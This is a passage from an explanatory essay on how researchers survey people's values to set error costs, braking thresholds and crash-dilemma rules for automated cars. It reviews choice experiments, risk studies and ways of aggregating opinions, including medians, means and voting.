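Participants' comments are more worrying than the survey average. One had "struggled to empathize with an AI" and didn't know what the AI gained from recognising moving objects. Another only developed a sense of what to rate higher or lower while taking the survey. Each person gave only about ten answers, so the early, uncertain ones make up a good part of the data. The psychologists on the team suspect that some participants spent so much effort on understanding the task and the sliders that they had little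 left for the moral question and fell back on rules of thumb. They also note that women tend to report more anxiety about computers than men do, so the gender difference might partly reflect how people coped with the interface.

One participant wrote that "school grades or grading from 1 to 10 would be easier." Chan and colleagues had chosen factors of ten because, in their earlier work, the network's output changed gradually only when the costs were that far apart. They also wanted people to see the numbers the software would use. Grades would be easier, but someone would then have to decide how many times worse a 9 is than an 8, which would be another hidden value judgment.

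Participants may have mostly read the words on the scale and ignored the numbers. If so, the slider positions were in effect grades from 0 to 6, and the researchers chose the factor of ten between one grade and the next. With a factor of three, the same positions would raise the outside group's threshold between human and road from 3.2% to about 16%. The survey can't show whether people went by the words or the numbers.

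The participants were volunteers who were probably more interested in the subject than most people. Of those who stated their age, 93% were under 30 and only 15 people were 39 or older. Nearly half mainly used public transport. The comments were in German, and the team warns that people in other regions might answer differently. The results therefore reflect the views of young people in one part of Germany more than those of the public. One of the paper's referees also pointed out that an organised group could deliberately distort an open online survey.

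The survey showed everyone the same pictures, taken from inside a car, and used only a line of text to ask the outside group to imagine standing on the street. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the difference in their answers is good evidence that perspective affects people's answers, assuming the difference wasn't due to chance. But people who actually saw the car approaching might have answered quite differently.

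Chan and colleagues, two of whom worked for Volkswagen and its software company CARIAD, also suggest that the car industry might use such a survey to find out what society expects of a car's perception, and think this might increase public trust. They have three reservations. Safety depends on the whole car, including the planner, so engineers have to derive the requirements for perception from the complete system. The survey questions would have to be clearer, or the answers might mislead. It might also be better to compare the software with what people see in a scene than to ask them what they expect a machine to see.

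The first reservation is the most serious, because participants had to guess what the car would do after each mistake. One participant thought the car should be programmed to swerve around any object, which would make mistaking one object for another fairly harmless in most cases. Others may have imagined emergency braking. Differences in their ratings could therefore reflect different guesses about the car's response rather than different values.

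### Showing people the consequences

Chan and colleagues suggest adding pictures of consequences to the survey, as bird's-eye views of the street that show which pedestrians the network detects and which it misses. They also recommend pictures from the assigned viewpoint, finer classes that distinguish vulnerable groups such as wheelchair users, and a driving simulator in which the scene moves and people have to decide immediately.

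Nobody appears to have repeated the survey with these changes. A later paper on driving, *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving* (2023), instead fills a cost matrix for misread traffic signs with estimates of fines and vehicle damage. For example, mistaking a speed-limit sign for a stop sign costs more than mistaking it for a construction sign. Fines have the advantage that a public authority has already set them, but their amounts also depend on what deters drivers, which has little to do with how bad a needless stop is for the people in the car.

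The closest test of showing people consequences comes from medicine. In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) asked ten people which of two cancer tests they would want their doctor to use. A chart for each test showed how many of 100 patients it classified correctly and incorrectly. Both tests used the same model with different thresholds. After every four comparisons, the software halved the range of possible values for the person's preferred threshold. It stopped after five rounds, when the range was narrower than 0.05. The formula from the two-class case then converted the threshold into a cost ratio.

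For six of the ten people, a missed cancer came out as six to seven times as bad as a false alarm. For the other four, the ratio ranged from about 1.8 to 31. Ali and colleagues then gave each person 15 further pairs of tests. The ratios correctly predicted about 91% of the choices on average, and 73% for the person they fitted worst. In interviews afterwards, everyone knew which mistake was worse, but nobody could say with full confidence how many times worse it was, which is the kind of number the Wuppertal survey had asked for. They agreed that comparing two tests was easier.

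The study is small, and its participants were all 25 to 28 years old with university degrees. It also didn't compare the method with people's direct guesses, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the extra effort adds. But the method has an advantage for a braking rule, because someone who picks the test with fewer missed cancers gets that test, whereas a participant in the Wuppertal survey could ask for fewer missed pedestrians and end up with more.

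Using this survey method for a car would be harder. The comparisons set a single threshold, while a matrix for six groups of classes has 30 costs. Reaching a threshold of 0.1% would take about ten rounds, or 40 comparisons, and counts out of 100 would be too coarse to show differences between such rare errors. People would have to see results for many thousands of objects, and they would again need to know what the car does after each mistake. Participants in the cancer study had similarly asked for a description of what a wrong result would mean for the patient.

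## Inferring values from the choices people make

The people in the cancer study found it easier to choose between two tests than to put a number on an error. Economists and market researchers have long made use of this in discrete choice experiments. People choose between options that differ in several ways, and a statistical model estimates how much each difference mattered to them. According to *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), this makes the results more reliable than those of other methods that ask people what they want.

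### From choices to weights

Most of these experiments use the logit model. It gives each option a utility U, which is the sum of the option's attributes x, each multiplied by a weight β:

U = β₁ · x₁ + β₂ · x₂ + …

The probability that someone chooses option A over option B is then

P(A) = exp(U_A) / (exp(U_A) + exp(U_B))

This is the softmax formula from the classifier, with utilities in place of raw scores. With more than two options, the denominator has one term for each option.

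Suppose people compare two settings for a car's software. Over the same distance, the car overlooks 2 pedestrians and makes 30 needless stops with setting A, and overlooks 3 pedestrians and makes 10 needless stops with setting B. Let the weights be −1 for each overlooked pedestrian and −0.04 for each needless stop.

- Utility of A: 2 × (−1) + 30 × (−0.04) = −3.2
- Utility of B: 3 × (−1) + 10 × (−0.04) = −3.4

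The difference is 0.2, so the model predicts that about 55% of people choose A.

Researchers work backwards from people's choices to find the weights that make those choices most probable. A single pair of settings isn't enough, because many combinations of weights give a difference of 0.2. People therefore have to compare many pairs with different mixtures of errors.

A cost-based rule uses the ratio of the two weights. Here one overlooked pedestrian is as bad as 1/0.04 = 25 needless stops, which gives a threshold of 1/26, or about 3.8%. In principle, a choice experiment could therefore be used to fill in a cost matrix.

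Doubling both weights leaves this ratio unchanged but raises the predicted share for A from 55% to 60%. The overall size of the weights therefore reflects how predictable the choices are, but not why some are hard to predict. If 55% of a group choose A, everyone may be wavering, or 55% may firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B.

Only differences in utility affect the choice. Adding 10 to the utilities of both A and B would not change the choice, so the sign of a single weight can be misleading.

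### Six attributes and 24 dilemmas

Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, used the logit model to build a formula with which a car could score its options. They recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, most of them students aged 18 to 24, and excluded two after attention checks. Each participant read 24 scenarios and chose between two actions by the car, or neither. The actions differed in six attributes:

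- physical harm, from none to death
- psychological harm
- how far the victim was responsible for the situation
- the victim's age
- how seriously the car broke traffic law
- environmental damage

The researchers did not ask people to weigh a severe injury or a death against a minor injury or no harm. They expected participants would always avoid the serious harm and ignore the other five attributes. They therefore added a rule to the formula that if only one of the two actions would cause severe injury or death, the car takes the other one. The estimated weights matter only when both actions are in the same harm group.

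The rule is plausible for harms that are certain to happen. But a braking rule has to weigh a small chance of a death against a large chance of a nuisance, and the experiment didn't measure how people do that, because none of the six attributes was a probability. Some participants asked for information about uncertainty, and the researchers replied that the car would take it into account when estimating the attributes.

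In the scenarios where the only alternative to severe injury was death, severe injury has a weight of +0.45 and death has a weight of −0.70. The predicted choice depends only on the gap between the weights. With a gap of 1.15 and everything else equal, 76% of people are predicted to choose the injury over the death. Weights of 0 and −1.15 would give the same prediction, so the positive weight for severe injury doesn't mean that participants approved of it.

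These are the gaps for all six attributes in the same scenarios:

| Change in one attribute | Change in utility |
|---|---|
| Severe injury to death | −1.15 |
| Moderate distress to severe trauma | −0.55 |
| Victim fully responsible to not responsible | −1.89 |
| Victim over 80 to child | −1.30 |
| Car's action fully legal to severe violation | −1.87 |
| Minimal to high environmental damage | −0.60 |

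Suppose a car can either stay within the law, in which case someone dies, or run a red light, in which case the same person is severely injured. The utilities in the table are −0.70 for the death and 0.45 − 1.87 = −1.42 for the injury. The model therefore predicts that 67% of participants would choose the option in which the person dies. If the table is taken literally, a car using the formula would make the same alarming choice.

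Participants almost certainly didn't want this. When asked which attributes a car should always consider, all of them named physical harm and only 13% named legality. In answer to another question, 21% said a car should never consider legality.

The likely explanation is that the experiment had too few scenarios. Only 12 involved severe injury or death, and each provides one comparison between two actions. The six attributes have 14 separate gaps between levels in these scenarios, so 12 comparisons can't determine them all. The remaining estimates depend on the roughly 3% of answers that rejected both actions. Gros and colleagues found that many of their estimates were strongly correlated, and they dropped or merged several before testing the model's predictions. Adding scenarios would probably help more than adding participants.

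A choice experiment can also reveal a preference that people would reject on reflection. Participants tended to spare younger people, although some doubted that this was justifiable. German rules bar a car from using age to decide whom to spare.

### What to compare 63.8% with

The simplified model correctly predicted 63.8% of the choices between two actions. Gros and colleagues compare this with the 50% expected from random guessing, which is a low standard.

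The paper's own measure of agreement between participants gives a better baseline for the model. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 if people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree, was 0.29. If the two actions were about equally popular overall, chance agreement is 50%, so two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer roughly 50% + 0.29 × 50% ≈ 64% of the time. Copying one other participant's answer would therefore have predicted a participant's choice about as well as the model did.

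Always predicting the more popular action in each scenario would have been at least as accurate as the model. If every scenario had split people 77 to 23, for example, two random participants would have agreed about 65% of the time, and predicting the popular action would have been right 77% of the time. With the same rate of agreement but more variation between scenarios, it would have been right less often. No formula that gives everyone the same answer, as a car's rule must, could do better than this, so some of the model's 36% error rate reflects disagreement between people.

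The test was also fairly easy. The researchers divided the answers into five nearly equal parts and used each in turn to test a model fitted to the other four. They presumably divided individual answers at random, so each model had been fitted to other people's answers to nearly every scenario. How well the model would predict choices in new situations is an open question, and that matters more for a car, which will face situations outside these 30 scenarios.

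Other researchers have applied the two-option version of the logit model, known as the Bradley–Terry model, to much larger collections of answers. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses data from the Moral Machine, the online survey of crash dilemmas, to estimate 24 weights for each of 137 countries. It excludes countries with fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios and those whose weights predicted less than half of the answers used to fit them. Random guessing would predict about half of the answers, so a country's inclusion is only weak evidence that its weights describe its people well.

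### A car between two other cars

In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) studied a situation closer to ordinary driving. They showed 1,807 people in Germany a picture of an automated car travelling between two other road users and asked each person to choose the car's position from 99 options. Each participant saw only one of 29 situations. The sample matched the population in age, gender and region.

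The instructions said that a collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved. The probability of colliding with a neighbour grew exponentially as the car moved closer to it, so the total probability of a collision was lowest in the middle position. Red bars showed the risk from each neighbour.

When both neighbouring cars had one passenger, people put the automated car almost exactly in the middle. When one car had more passengers than the other, they moved the automated car away from it. Each extra passenger shifted the position by about two places on average, and with five passengers on one side and one on the other, the automated car ended up around ten places from the middle.

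Driving closer to the car with fewer passengers can reduce deaths even if it causes more collisions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an empty automated car drives midway between a car with five passengers and a car with one. In every million trips it hits each car once, killing everyone inside, for a total of two collisions and six deaths. Moving towards the car with one passenger might halve the risk of hitting the fuller car and double the risk of hitting the emptier one. There would then be 2.5 collisions but only 4.5 deaths per million trips.

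Participants therefore accepted more collisions to make the worse one less likely. They rejected simply minimising collisions, which treats every collision as equally bad, much as the most-probable-class rule treats all errors as equally bad. But because they saw bars instead of numerical probabilities, the study doesn't show how many extra collisions they would accept to prevent one death.

People made nearly the same choice when they imagined riding in the automated car, even though leaving the middle increased their own risk. The shift per passenger was 1.6 positions, compared with 2.2 for an empty car. This difference could easily be due to chance, but with only about 490 people in each group, the study couldn't rule out that passengers care considerably less about the others.

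To check whether participants had understood that they were putting themselves at risk, Krügel and Uhl invited about 100 of them back and asked where the car's own collision risk was lowest. Those who could move the car placed it in the middle on average, and 92% of the whole group answered a written question correctly. Misunderstanding is therefore unlikely to explain the result. A more serious doubt is whether people identified with a passenger in a drawing. Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the study with participants losing money whenever "their" car crashes.

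The researchers also replaced one of the cars with a cyclist. People gave the cyclist slightly more room than a car with one passenger, but this difference could have been due to chance. Every collision was fatal, so the cyclist was no more vulnerable than anyone else. On a real street, greater vulnerability is the main reason to give cyclists more room.

The German result seems to hold elsewhere. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, report strikingly similar preferences among nearly 11,000 people in eight countries. Most considered both the probability and severity of a collision.

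### When the risk to oneself is large

de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, put much larger risks into a more familiar dilemma. In four online experiments, Americans programmed an imaginary car that could either drive into five pedestrians or swerve into a wall and endanger its driver, the participant. The instructions gave the probability of a serious injury, which could include death.

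Most people chose to swerve. In the first experiment, the driver and the pedestrians always faced the same probability of injury, and fewer people swerved as it rose from 10% to 90%. A simple weighted sum of expected injuries doesn't predict this. At 10%, swerving replaces 0.5 expected injuries with 0.1, and at 90% it replaces 4.5 with 0.9. The advantage of swerving grows with the risk, so anyone who swerves at 10% to minimize this sum should also swerve at 90%. Some participants apparently gave their own injury much more weight once it became likely.

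In the third experiment, 111 people specified how high the risk to the pedestrians had to be before the car should swerve, for several levels of risk to the driver. On average, this threshold rose with the driver's risk but stayed below it.

A threshold somewhat below the driver's own risk can still reflect considerable selfishness, because there are five pedestrians. If the driver's risk is 50%, someone who counts all six people equally would swerve once each pedestrian's risk exceeded 10%, a fifth of the driver's. Someone who waited until it reached 50% would be treating their own injury as five times as bad as a pedestrian's. The average threshold also combines very different people, since the researchers counted those who would always swerve as 0 and those who never would as 100.

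These results conflict less with Krügel and Uhl's than they might seem to. A slightly higher chance of a very rare collision adds little to a passenger's expected harm, while a 90% chance of serious injury adds a great deal. Most decisions in ordinary driving involve the first kind of risk. People may therefore agree more readily about how much room to leave a cyclist than about whom to sacrifice in a crash.

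Before choosing, 200 people in the fourth experiment read how earlier participants had supposedly decided. Those who read that swerving was common swerved more often than those who read that it was rare. If people adapt to what they think others do, a survey's results partly depend on what the participants have recently heard, which is a reason to be cautious about using such answers.

### Asking for reasons

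A choice experiment can only measure how people weigh the attributes that researchers include. In the study by Gros and colleagues, just 19% of participants thought that the six attributes fully covered a car's decisions. Other researchers therefore ask people what a car should consider.

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 experts on automated driving and sorted their reasons into 13 categories, such as safety, traffic law, fairness, comfort, efficiency and local custom. They also showed the experts a video of an automated car stuck behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. A double yellow line prohibited overtaking, but the opposite lane was empty and the passenger had an important meeting.

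Only one expert, a specialist in the law of automated vehicles, said outright that the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several thought it should cross the line. Many expected a human driver to take control and pass the cyclist, whatever the software did.

Experts on both sides appealed to safety. Staying behind the cyclist avoids a risky manoeuvre, but it disrupts traffic and can make the cyclist nervous. Giving safety more weight wouldn't resolve the dispute, because the experts disagreed about which action was safer. That is partly a factual question, which engineers could investigate by measuring what happens when cars wait behind cyclists.

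The experts also imagined different circumstances. Some assumed that a driver could take over, and one thought that British law would allow the car to pass if the cyclist was slow enough. Interviews can bring out such assumptions, which would look like differences in values in a choice experiment. But interviews don't provide weights. The researchers found the experts through their own contacts and recommendations, and they didn't recruit any cyclists to say what it is like to have an automated car behind them.

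Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, propose to begin with situations in which values collide:

1. Developers write down rough assumptions about what the people affected care about.
2. They build a simple model of the car and the other road users, including what each wants, believes and can do.
3. A computer searches the model for situations in which not all of these aims can be met.
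4. Developers show those situations to the people concerned, for example as animations.
5. They correct the model and repeat the search until it matches what people expect.

Their example is a car that passes cyclists at a legal distance but still frightens them. Developers would first model a car that gives little weight to a cyclist's comfort and use a computer to find legal but unpleasant passes. They would then show cyclists these passes in different light and on different road surfaces. The cyclists might mention noise or splashing water, which the developers hadn't considered.

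This is still a proposal, and its success depends on the model. If nobody includes puddles in the model, the search won't find the conflict about splashing, which will come up only if a cyclist mentions it. The method also doesn't determine how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a given amount of splashing. But it could be used before a choice experiment to identify the attributes, which would be better than having researchers choose them alone.

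A third approach varies the reasons and measures how people's judgments change. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, described or showed human drivers in minor traffic situations. In one, a caring or an abusive parent is driving a child to school, stops at a yellow light or speeds up, and arrives safely or has a small accident. The three parts stand for the agent, the deed and the consequence. A group of 457 professional ethicists rated how acceptable the driver's behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 10. Half read a text, and half watched a video:

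| Difference in average rating | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Good driver compared with bad driver | +1.06 | +3.72 |
| Obeying the rule compared with breaking it | −1.37 | +1.66 |
| No collision compared with collision | +1.97 | +0.13 |

The driver's character mattered most overall, and it had by far the largest effect among 146 students who watched similar scenes on a 360-degree screen. The researchers suggest that a car could express good character through gentle braking or courtesy at intersections, but they tested something very different. Their bad drivers included an abusive parent and a man who was violent towards animals, and people's opinions of such drivers are weak evidence about how hard a car should brake.

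The differences between text and video are more useful, because they show that the choice of format can affect the answer at least as much as the choice of participants. Ethicists who read about a driver rated breaking a rule higher than obeying it, while those who watched the same story rated obeying higher. A collision affected the ratings a great deal in the text and hardly at all in the video. Cecchini and colleagues have no firm explanation for the reversal. Gros and colleagues used only text, so their weight for legality might have been quite different with videos, and there is no obvious reason to prefer a weight from one format over the other.

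### When the choice is real, or comes up again

All these methods rely on imagined situations. Economists use the term hypothetical bias for the gap between what people say they would choose and what they choose when they bear the consequences. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) collects definitions of the term, many of which compare what people say they would pay with what they actually pay. Researchers can measure this gap for a product by selling it to some participants. They can't expose people to real collisions, so nobody knows how large the gap is for the choices in these studies. A driving simulator or a small financial loss would measure only part of the gap.

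Krügel and Uhl see an advantage in the gap between what people endorse and how they drive. In traffic, drivers follow their immediate interests even if they believe they should leave others more room. A car could keep to the principle its passenger endorsed beforehand. This is a good argument for treating considered answers as better guidance than how people drive, but it works only if people stand by the principle when they buy a car or order a taxi. In earlier research on crash dilemmas, people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives but preferred to buy cars that would protect their passengers.

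People may also answer the same question differently on another day. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs came up in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order.

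In the larger of two studies, with 52 people, almost everyone gave consistent answers to the three easy cases. In the three controversial ones, participants went against their own more frequent answer 12% to 14% of the time. Only five participants were perfectly consistent in all six cases. Boerstler and colleagues also cite research on trolley-style dilemmas, in which 8% to 20% of people changed their minds about whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

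People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. They changed their minds most often when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients about equally. The logit model predicts this, because two options with nearly the same utility each have a probability of being chosen close to 50%. Some inconsistency is therefore compatible with the model, provided that the weights stay the same.

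To find out whether people's priorities change between sessions, the researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs. Because 60 answers aren't many, even a perfectly consistent person would produce somewhat different models, so the researchers repeated the procedure with artificial answers generated by a fixed rule. Those models agreed on 89% of pairs. The difference of nine percentage points suggests that people's priorities, or their ways of deciding, shifted between sessions.

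Nobody has run the same test on choices about automated cars, but some participants in the study by Gros and colleagues said they might answer differently if they saw a scenario again. Random changes of mind partly cancel out when a rule for a whole fleet draws on many people's answers. They would matter more for a car that learned its owner's values from a single questionnaire.

They also make people's values look more different than they are. In the kidney study, models of two different people agreed on 73% of pairs, only about six percentage points less than two models of the same person. The comparison understates how much people differ, because the models of different people were based on more data, from all the sessions. Even so, researchers who survey each person only once can't tell two people who disagree from two people who would each have answered differently the next day.

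## Whose values count and how to combine them

Even if people never changed their minds, their answers would conflict, because they want different things from a car as passengers than as pedestrians. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, measured this conflict in six online surveys of Americans. In one, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But in another survey, only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian.

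People were less willing to buy a car that minimised deaths than one that always protected its passengers. In a third survey, participants imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member, and rated how likely they were to buy each car on a scale from 1 to 100. The median was 50 for the car that protected its passengers and 19 for the one that minimised deaths, even if that meant killing the participant and their companion. In a fourth survey, people divided 100 points among several kinds of software. Software that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points when people judged its morality, 50 when they chose software for other people's cars and 33 when they chose it for their own.

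Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each person gains by leaving the cooperation to others. Their surveys dealt with situations in which someone was certain to die. Hardly any braking decision is like that, but caution can create the same problem. Suppose a town has 1,000 residents with one car each. Each car on a cautious setting delays its owner by two hours a year and makes the streets safer by an amount that all the residents together value at five hours of their time. If everyone uses the setting, each resident loses two hours and gains the equivalent of five, but a resident who uses it alone loses two hours and gains the equivalent of only 18 seconds.

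### How the role changes the answer

In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) randomly assigned nearly 1,400 people in Germany the role of passenger, pedestrian or observer. Participants saw sketches of a car that would hit either an obstacle, killing everyone inside, or the people on the road, and had 15 seconds to choose between the two. Those in the pedestrian role were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those in the passenger role were the least.

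In every role, people increasingly favoured saving the larger group as that group grew. With one passenger and several pedestrians, most people in the passenger role would sacrifice themselves. The gap between the views of passengers and pedestrians narrowed in some experiments but remained even at ten lives to one. Another experiment used an indirect questioning technique that hides each person's answer but reveals the group's total. It gave no sign that people had exaggerated their willingness to sacrifice themselves to look good.

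The observers had nothing at stake, so their answers are a rough guide to what a neutral person would want. When five or ten pedestrians were at risk, observers answered much like people in the pedestrian role. In one of the two experiments with several passengers and one pedestrian, they answered much like those in the passenger role. They apparently gave more weight to the number of lives than to who was in the car.

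Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, found that people also change their own answers when their situation changes. They asked 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan which rule they would want in a car they bought. In the UK, 23% chose a car that always saves its occupants, and another 23% chose one that always saves pedestrians. When participants imagined a young relative who often rode in the car, 57% wanted it to save the occupants, and 50% wanted it to save pedestrians when the relative was often a pedestrian.

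In the Wuppertal survey, the role participants were randomly assigned also affected the error costs. Surveys of car buyers and of people at a bus stop could therefore produce different rules even if both groups had the same underlying values. Most people are both passengers and pedestrians in a given week, so it seems fairer to ask which rule they would want if they didn't know which they would be. Takaguchi and colleagues came close to this when they asked which single rule all cars should follow and reminded participants that they might be in either position. Participants still disagreed, both within and between countries. About 55% of the British chose saving the most people, while about 55% of the Japanese chose saving pedestrians.

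If the countries really differ, the rule should probably depend on where the car is driving, as traffic law does, because in Japan it is Japanese pedestrians who bear the risk, whether the car's owner is Japanese or British.

### One rule, personal settings or a public rule

A manufacturer can give all its cars the same rule, as Uber did with its test fleet. Engineers then have only one rule to test, and pedestrians can learn what to expect from a car without knowing its owner. But the manufacturer's customers are the people inside the car, which could influence the rule it chooses. The British participants' choices between cars at different prices implied that they would need a discount of about £10,700 to accept a car that always saves pedestrians instead of one that saves the most people, but only about £3,200 to accept one that always saves its occupants. In Japan, by contrast, people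 would pay about £4,200 extra for the car that always saves pedestrians.

A personal setting would let each owner choose. Cars on sale in 2025 and 2026 already offer modest versions of this. Drivers can usually choose the gap that adaptive cruise control keeps from the car in front. At 100 km/h, a one-second gap is 28 metres and a two-second gap is 56 metres. Tesla's supervised driving software has had speed profiles ranging from "Sloth" to "Mad Max" since October 2025, and the faster ones change lanes more often. Many cars also let the driver choose whether collision warnings sound early or late. Of these settings, this is the closest to a threshold, because earlier warnings mean more false alarms and fewer missed hazards, though the driver still decides whether to brake.

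Takaguchi and colleagues favour personal settings because they expect such settings to increase sales of driverless cars. Before participants read about the different rules, 74% of the British and 82% of the Japanese said they would probably buy a driverless car. If every car had to save its occupants, the British figure fell to 47%. If every car had to save pedestrians, the Japanese figure fell to 60%. They argue that, because driverless cars might prevent most crashes, letting buyers choose a selfish rule would save more lives than imposing a better rule that leads them to keep driving ordinary cars.

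The survey had no question about how likely people were to buy a car if they could choose its rule. Some of the fall may also have come from reading about who would die. A more direct estimate is the share of people who would probably buy a car under at least one of the three rules, which was 77% in the UK and 79% in Japan. These answers suggest that choice would help, but they were about a situation in which all cars followed the same rule. Someone who would buy a car if all cars protected pedestrians might change their mind if other owners could set theirs to protect the occupants.

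The main objection to personal settings is that pedestrians don't get to choose the settings of the cars they meet. This matters little for settings that mostly affect the people inside, such as how briskly the car pulls away on an empty road. It matters much more for a setting that raises how probable it must be that an object is human before the car stops, because this saves the passenger a few needless stops but increases the risk to people outside the car.

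A public authority could represent both sides, but Bonnefon and colleagues found little enthusiasm for regulation. On a scale from 0 to 100, average agreement with legally enforcing sacrifices stayed below the midpoint in every scenario. The median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. They warn that a rule meant to save lives could therefore increase deaths by delaying the switch to safer cars.

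Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people a year would die if all cars were human-driven, 20 if all were automated, and 19 if all were automated with a mandatory sacrifice rule. If half the traffic is automated without the rule, 60 people die. If the rule reduces the automated share to 45%, about 64 die, even though each automated car is slightly safer.

This is a good reason not to regulate rare dilemmas in a way that frightens buyers, but a weaker reason to leave ordinary braking thresholds unregulated. Participants were reacting to a car that would deliberately kill them, and a threshold that causes a few extra stops is unlikely to provoke the same reaction. Bonnefon and colleagues caution that they recorded opinion at the very beginning of a public debate. People who now hail a driverless taxi accept the company's decision rule without knowing what it is.

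The options can also be combined. An authority could require every car to treat an object as human if the probability that it is human is at least 1%, and let owners choose a lower threshold. The authority would also need to limit how low owners can set it, because a car that stops constantly endangers the people behind it.

### Why averaging is a value choice

Whoever sets the rule may want to base it on many people's answers, which means combining them somehow. Suppose one person thinks a missed pedestrian is as bad as 100 false alarms, and another thinks it is as bad as 1,000,000. There are several ways to average their views:

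| Method | Combined cost ratio | Threshold for "human" |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two thresholds | 201 | 0.5% |
| Geometric mean of the ratios | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Arithmetic mean of the ratios | 500,050 | 0.0002% |

The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. The Wuppertal team in effect used the geometric mean when they averaged slider positions. With the arithmetic mean, the ratio would be 50 times as high and the threshold a fiftieth as large. All three methods weight the two people equally, but on different scales.

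The best argument for the arithmetic mean is that it seems fair to add up everyone's losses and minimise the total. However, we can't tell from a person's ratio whether they care a great deal about missed pedestrians or very little about false alarms. If each person's false alarm counts as 1, the two people's missed pedestrians count as 100 and 1,000,000, and the combined ratio is 500,050. If each person's missed pedestrian counts as 1, their false alarms count as 0.01 and 0.000001, and the combined ratio is about 200. We can't tell from their answers which unit is correct.

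The geometric mean avoids this problem because it gives the same ratio in either unit, but people can still gain influence by exaggerating. Suppose five people answer 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 1,000,000. If the last person says a billion instead, the geometric mean rises from about 1,600 to about 6,300, and the arithmetic mean rises from about 202,000 to about 200 million. The median, the middle answer, stays at 1,000.

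The median is also the ratio a majority would choose over any other, provided that everyone prefers ratios closer to their own. The people who answered 10, 100 and 1,000 would vote for 1,000 over anything higher, and those who answered 1,000, 10,000 and 1,000,000 would vote for 1,000 over anything lower. This makes the median attractive for setting a single threshold.

It works less well when people rate each error separately, as they did in the Wuppertal survey. Suppose three people give these costs:

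| Person | Missed pedestrian | False alarm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| B | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Median of each column | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |

The median of the three ratios is 10, which is also the ratio two of the three people want. But a cost matrix filled with the median cost of each error would contain 1,000 and 10, so the car would use a ratio of 100. A survey team would have to decide whether to take the median before or after calculating the ratios. With 30 costs instead of two, a single matrix can't make every ratio equal the median of people's ratios.

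### Letting models of people vote

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposed a different way to combine people's views. Software learns a model of each person's preferences from 18 million choices that 1.3 million people made in crash dilemmas on the Moral Machine website, then merges the models into one. When a car faces a dilemma, the software uses the merged model to predict how everyone would rank the options, and a voting rule chooses among them. The vote is used only when all technical ways of avoiding the dilemma have failed and the law does not settle it.

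Different voting rules can produce different winners from the same rankings, and even under a single rule, removing losing options can change the winner. An example adapted from the paper uses the Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher people rank it. Half the voters rank a car's options, from best to worst, as slow down, change lane, sound the horn, brake hard, pull over. The other half rank them as brake hard, pull over, slow down, change lane, sound the horn. With 4 points for first place and 0 for last, slowing down beats braking hard by 6 points to 5. If the street is too narrow to change lane and the horn is broken, only three options remain. With 2 points for first place and 0 for last, braking hard now beats slowing down by 3 points to 2, although no voter's preferences have changed.

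Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this can't happen with the Borda count in their model, where each option has an average utility and people's own utilities vary randomly around it, in the same way for every option. They also prove that the option with the highest average wins or ties for first under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support.

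The result depends on first merging all the voters into one model, which brings back the problem of averaging. Suppose 60 people slightly prefer slowing down to braking hard, by 0.2 units of utility, and 40 people strongly prefer braking hard, by 1 unit. In an ordinary vote, slowing down wins by 60 to 40. If the software averages people's utilities, braking hard wins by 0.28 units, and the merged model predicts that 61% of people prefer it. Braking hard might be the better outcome, because the minority feels more strongly, but it isn't what the majority voted for.

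Any form of majority rule can also be unfair to the people at risk. If 90 people who mostly drive want a threshold of 10% and 10 people who mostly walk want 0.1%, the median is 10%. Some pedestrians are young children, who don't answer surveys. One could give more weight to people who bear more of the risk, or set limits that no majority can override, such as a maximum threshold or a rule that no group may be worse off than with human drivers. Because these limits are meant to restrain the vote, they would need a justification independent of it.

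Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, call the combining of values "fundamentally a normative and social choice problem, not merely an optimization problem". The examples above support this. More data would make estimates of what people want more precise, but it wouldn't determine which average to use or whose interests need protection.

### Forty million opinions

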